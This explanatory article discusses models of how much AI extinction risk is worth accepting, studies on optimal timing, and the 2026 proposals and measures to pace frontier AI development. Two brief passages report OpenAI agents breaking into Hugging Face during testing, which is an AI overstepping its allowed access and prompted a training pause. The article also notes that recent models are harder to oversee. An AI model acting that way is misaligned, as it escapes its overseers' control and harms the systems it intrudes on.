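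| Consumption rises | Largest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10-fold | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 55-fold | 40% | 14% | 8% |
| 1 million-fold | 70% | 14% | 8% |
| without limit | 100% | 14% | 8% |

With γ at 2, unlimited wealth raises the value of a life from 6 to only 7, so the bet makes sense only if the risk is below one in seven. With logarithmic utility, the value of added wealth has no upper limit, so a large enough gain justifies almost any risk, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

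His full model gives lower ceilings, because people would go on getting 2% richer each year without AI. In this version, the whole risk comes at the moment people start using the AI:

| γ | 10% growth a year | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
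| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

"Longer lives" means AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This changes the acceptable risk so much because an extra year of life, unlike an extra dollar, does not lose value as people get richer. If lives lasted twice as long and nobody discounted the future, a risk of up to 50% would be acceptable even with no gain in wealth. With Jones's discounting, halving the death rate makes the future worth about a third more, which by itself justifies a risk of around 25%.

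If an AI takeover meant extinction, people with a γ of 2 or 3 would find a 10% risk of it (roughly Christiano's figure for the next year) too high, unless AI also made their lives much longer. The case for taking a large risk in this model therefore depends mostly on medicine. The model also assumes that people get the medicine now or never. If a safer route led to the same cures ten years later, taking the risk would only bring them ten years sooner.

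Jones also tries giving future generations more weight. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, this lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because extinction would destroy more. If people live longer, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Much of this increase comes from population growth, since the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die. Jones says the effect does not depend on this, but the supporting example, in which the number of births is fixed and lives become twice as long, justifies a risk of only 50%.

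In a simpler version of the model, the risk builds up the longer people run the AI. Suppose growth is 10% a year and the chance of extinction is 1% a year. With logarithmic utility, people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and taken a 4% risk. If the chance of extinction is 2% a year, they should not start at all in either case. Jones says he made these risks up, so the results mainly show how much the answer can change when a guess is wrong by a factor of two.

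The model leaves out safety research. Jones notes that it may be best to delay the AI for as long as the risk can still fall. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. In 2025, Houlden corrected an error that had hidden some cases in which a pause was best.

### Bostrom on how long to wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would increase their life expectancy if

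(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, which suggests that they value later years less. Bostrom accounts for this with a mild adjustment taken from health economics. It makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times, and lowers the limit on acceptable risk only to about 93%.

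These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. If people can instead wait while safety research lowers the risk, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually between zero and a few years. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers can then study the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

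That plan requires a company to stop just when continuing would be most profitable. It also assumes that the system is safe to study, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while they were still being tested. Bostrom himself warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

A simplified version of the reasoning shows what the length of the wait depends on. To have the best chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, people should keep waiting as long as

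yearly fall in AI risk > yearly chance of dying while waiting × (1 − AI risk)

The table gives the best wait when the AI risk starts at 20%:

| Safety research cuts the AI risk each year by | Chance of dying while waiting: 2.5% a year | 0.8% a year | 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| a half | 2.5 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| a fifth | 3 years | 8 years | 17 years |
| a twentieth | no wait | 8 years | 46 years |

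The 2.5% comes from Bostrom's model, which assumes a constant death rate that leaves people 40 years on average. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, or about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people are young and unlikely to die soon, so his model makes the chance of dying during a short wait look about three times as high as it is. At the actual death rate, even slow safety research is worth waiting several years for.

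The last column is for people who care about the survival of humanity as a whole. New generations replace those who die of ordinary causes, so the relevant risk is that something else wipes out humanity during the wait. The 0.1% is an assumption, but any low figure leads to a much longer wait.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately counts only people now alive. In a forum post of the paper, he tells readers not to fixate on the numbers and says a final judgement would have to include other important factors. Critics object that this restriction decides the result. Even people who care only about those now alive may want their children and their culture to continue, and a sum of life-years doesn't count that wish.

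Another problem is that the formula uses averages, so it treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Few people would accept the second option. Jones points out that his model also treats a one-in-ten chance of extinction like the death of one person in ten, and that many people would want to be more careful about extinction.

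People would also disagree about the best date for deployment. By Bostrom's reasoning, old and sick people should want superintelligence sooner than young and healthy ones, and Jones's model implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich ones.

### Changing the order

People can also try to change which technologies come first. Differential development means developing safety and defensive technology sooner and delaying dangerous technology. Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002, long before his work on timing.

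Suppose AI that can design a pandemic virus is three years away, and good defences against such a virus are six years away. If the chance of a release is 5% in each year without defences, the total risk over the three-year gap is about 14%. Delaying the dangerous AI by three years, or getting the defences three years sooner, would remove that risk, and the world would still end up with the same technologies.

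Slowing both technologies equally would increase the risk. If both took twice as long, the gap between them would grow from three years to six, and the risk would rise to about 26%. A pause in AI reduces the danger only if work on defences continues during it. Continuing that work is realistic for defences that need factories and construction, but less so for those that need advanced AI.

Governments could speed up defences by paying for them. Chan and colleagues suggest tax incentives, prizes, computing power for safety research and promises to buy a product once someone has developed it. Delaying dangerous capabilities is harder, because the same biological model may design both viruses and vaccines. Its developer can restrict some uses of the model, but often cannot build one that has only the useful capabilities.

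### The proposals of 2026

Companies that want to slow down face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma. They might all prefer to develop AI more slowly, but each does better by not slowing down, whatever the others do. Most of the proposals made in 2026 try to solve this by binding several companies at once.

On 28 July, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement of support and argues that if nobody prepares,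 companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

By September, Amodei wanted AI development to slow down immediately because he had become convinced that the risks required more than extra safety research. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside their offices. The law would also let the government block risky training and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

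The 90-day wait would have more effect as AI research got faster. If a company needed six months to build each model, the wait would make the cycle 50% longer. If AI cut the six months to one, the wait would make the cycle four times as long. No company could build more than about four such models a year. By Ord's reasoning, that would rule out a singularity, but each model could still be far better than the last. Companies might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, so its effect would depend heavily on how the law defined "much stronger".

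In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan as requiring safeguards before each increase.

Such a limit needs a unit of measurement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, which usually comes with greater general ability. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to encourage others to do the same.

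In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December, gave the company's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he thinks a limit on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. He also thinks companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

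Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much AI progress a limit on perplexity would fail to prevent. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a strict limit would cut the pace of AI progress by about half at most. Ivanov is not sure that they do, and companies under a limit would put more effort into whatever it did not cover.

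Chan and colleagues do not propose a specific limit. They set governments three priorities:

- **Find out what is happening.** Companies would report how much of their research AI does and how fast it is improving. Outside inspectors might work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear power plants.
- **Prepare ways to steer and slow it.** Governments could set conditions for expanding automated research or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They would also need ways to check that companies and other countries were keeping to an agreement.
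- **Prepare to adapt.** This includes emergency plans, medical defences and legal limits on the government's own use of AI.

They want to start now because an intelligence explosion could move faster than normal lawmaking. Governments would have to agree on the rules in advance and bring them into force when the evidence justified it.

| Proposal | What would slow AI down | Who would enforce it |
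|---|---|---|
| July letter | nothing yet, only tools for later | the US government, with companies and other countries |
| Amodei's November plan | a wait between models, and power to block risky training | the US government |
| OpenAI's plan | limits on capability that rise as safeguards improve | companies, by agreement |
| Chan and colleagues | conditions on automated research, if governments decide they need them | governments, with outside auditors |

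### Objections from both sides

Some critics see these plans as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used that term for Amodei's November plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but does not think the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown.

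The charge that the rules protect the leading companies is truer of some rules than others. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company a larger share of its income than a big one, so they tend to protect the leaders. A wait that applies only to the most capable models restricts the leaders first and gives others time to catch up. Chan and colleagues worry about a different abuse, in which a government uses its power over the pace of deployment to hold back every company except a favourite.

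Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, partly because of competition with China. If American companies were six months ahead, two 90-day delays could erase their lead unless Chinese companies also waited. Amodei therefore wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips while it seeks an agreement with China. These aims may conflict, since China has less reason to accept limits from a country that is trying to hold it back.

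Delay also loses any lives that AI would have saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 15 million people die in 90 days, or 0.2% of the world's population. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a 90-day delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.2 percentage points. Ten such delays, or two and a half years, would have to lower the risk by nearly two percentage points. The actual loss of life would be smaller, because AI could not prevent every death and many cures would still have to wait for trials.

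Others think the plans are far too weak. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's article, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He argues that a limit companies can keep raising may never stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure for it. If they are right that no current method could make superintelligence safe, a 90-day wait would only postpone the disaster. The shorter delays make sense only if people can learn enough during them to lower the risk, and Chan and colleagues note that recent models have become harder to oversee.

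### What companies and governments had adopted by December 2026

Companies had imposed most of the limits in force on themselves. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), it had also promised to wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve the next one, and to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. A 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations of models a year. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the limits to cost the company much.

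After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, as Stan reported in September. The pause was voluntary, so OpenAI could end it at any time.

Governments had done more about sharing information than about the pace of deployment. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended placing evaluators inside companies across the industry, and the United States set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. California and New York had passed laws on AI transparency, and the European Union had a code of practice. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either do not properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which figures companies must report.

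Amodei's waiting period was still only an outline for a law. OpenAI and Anthropic had published figures for how well their models predict text but had not agreed on a limit.
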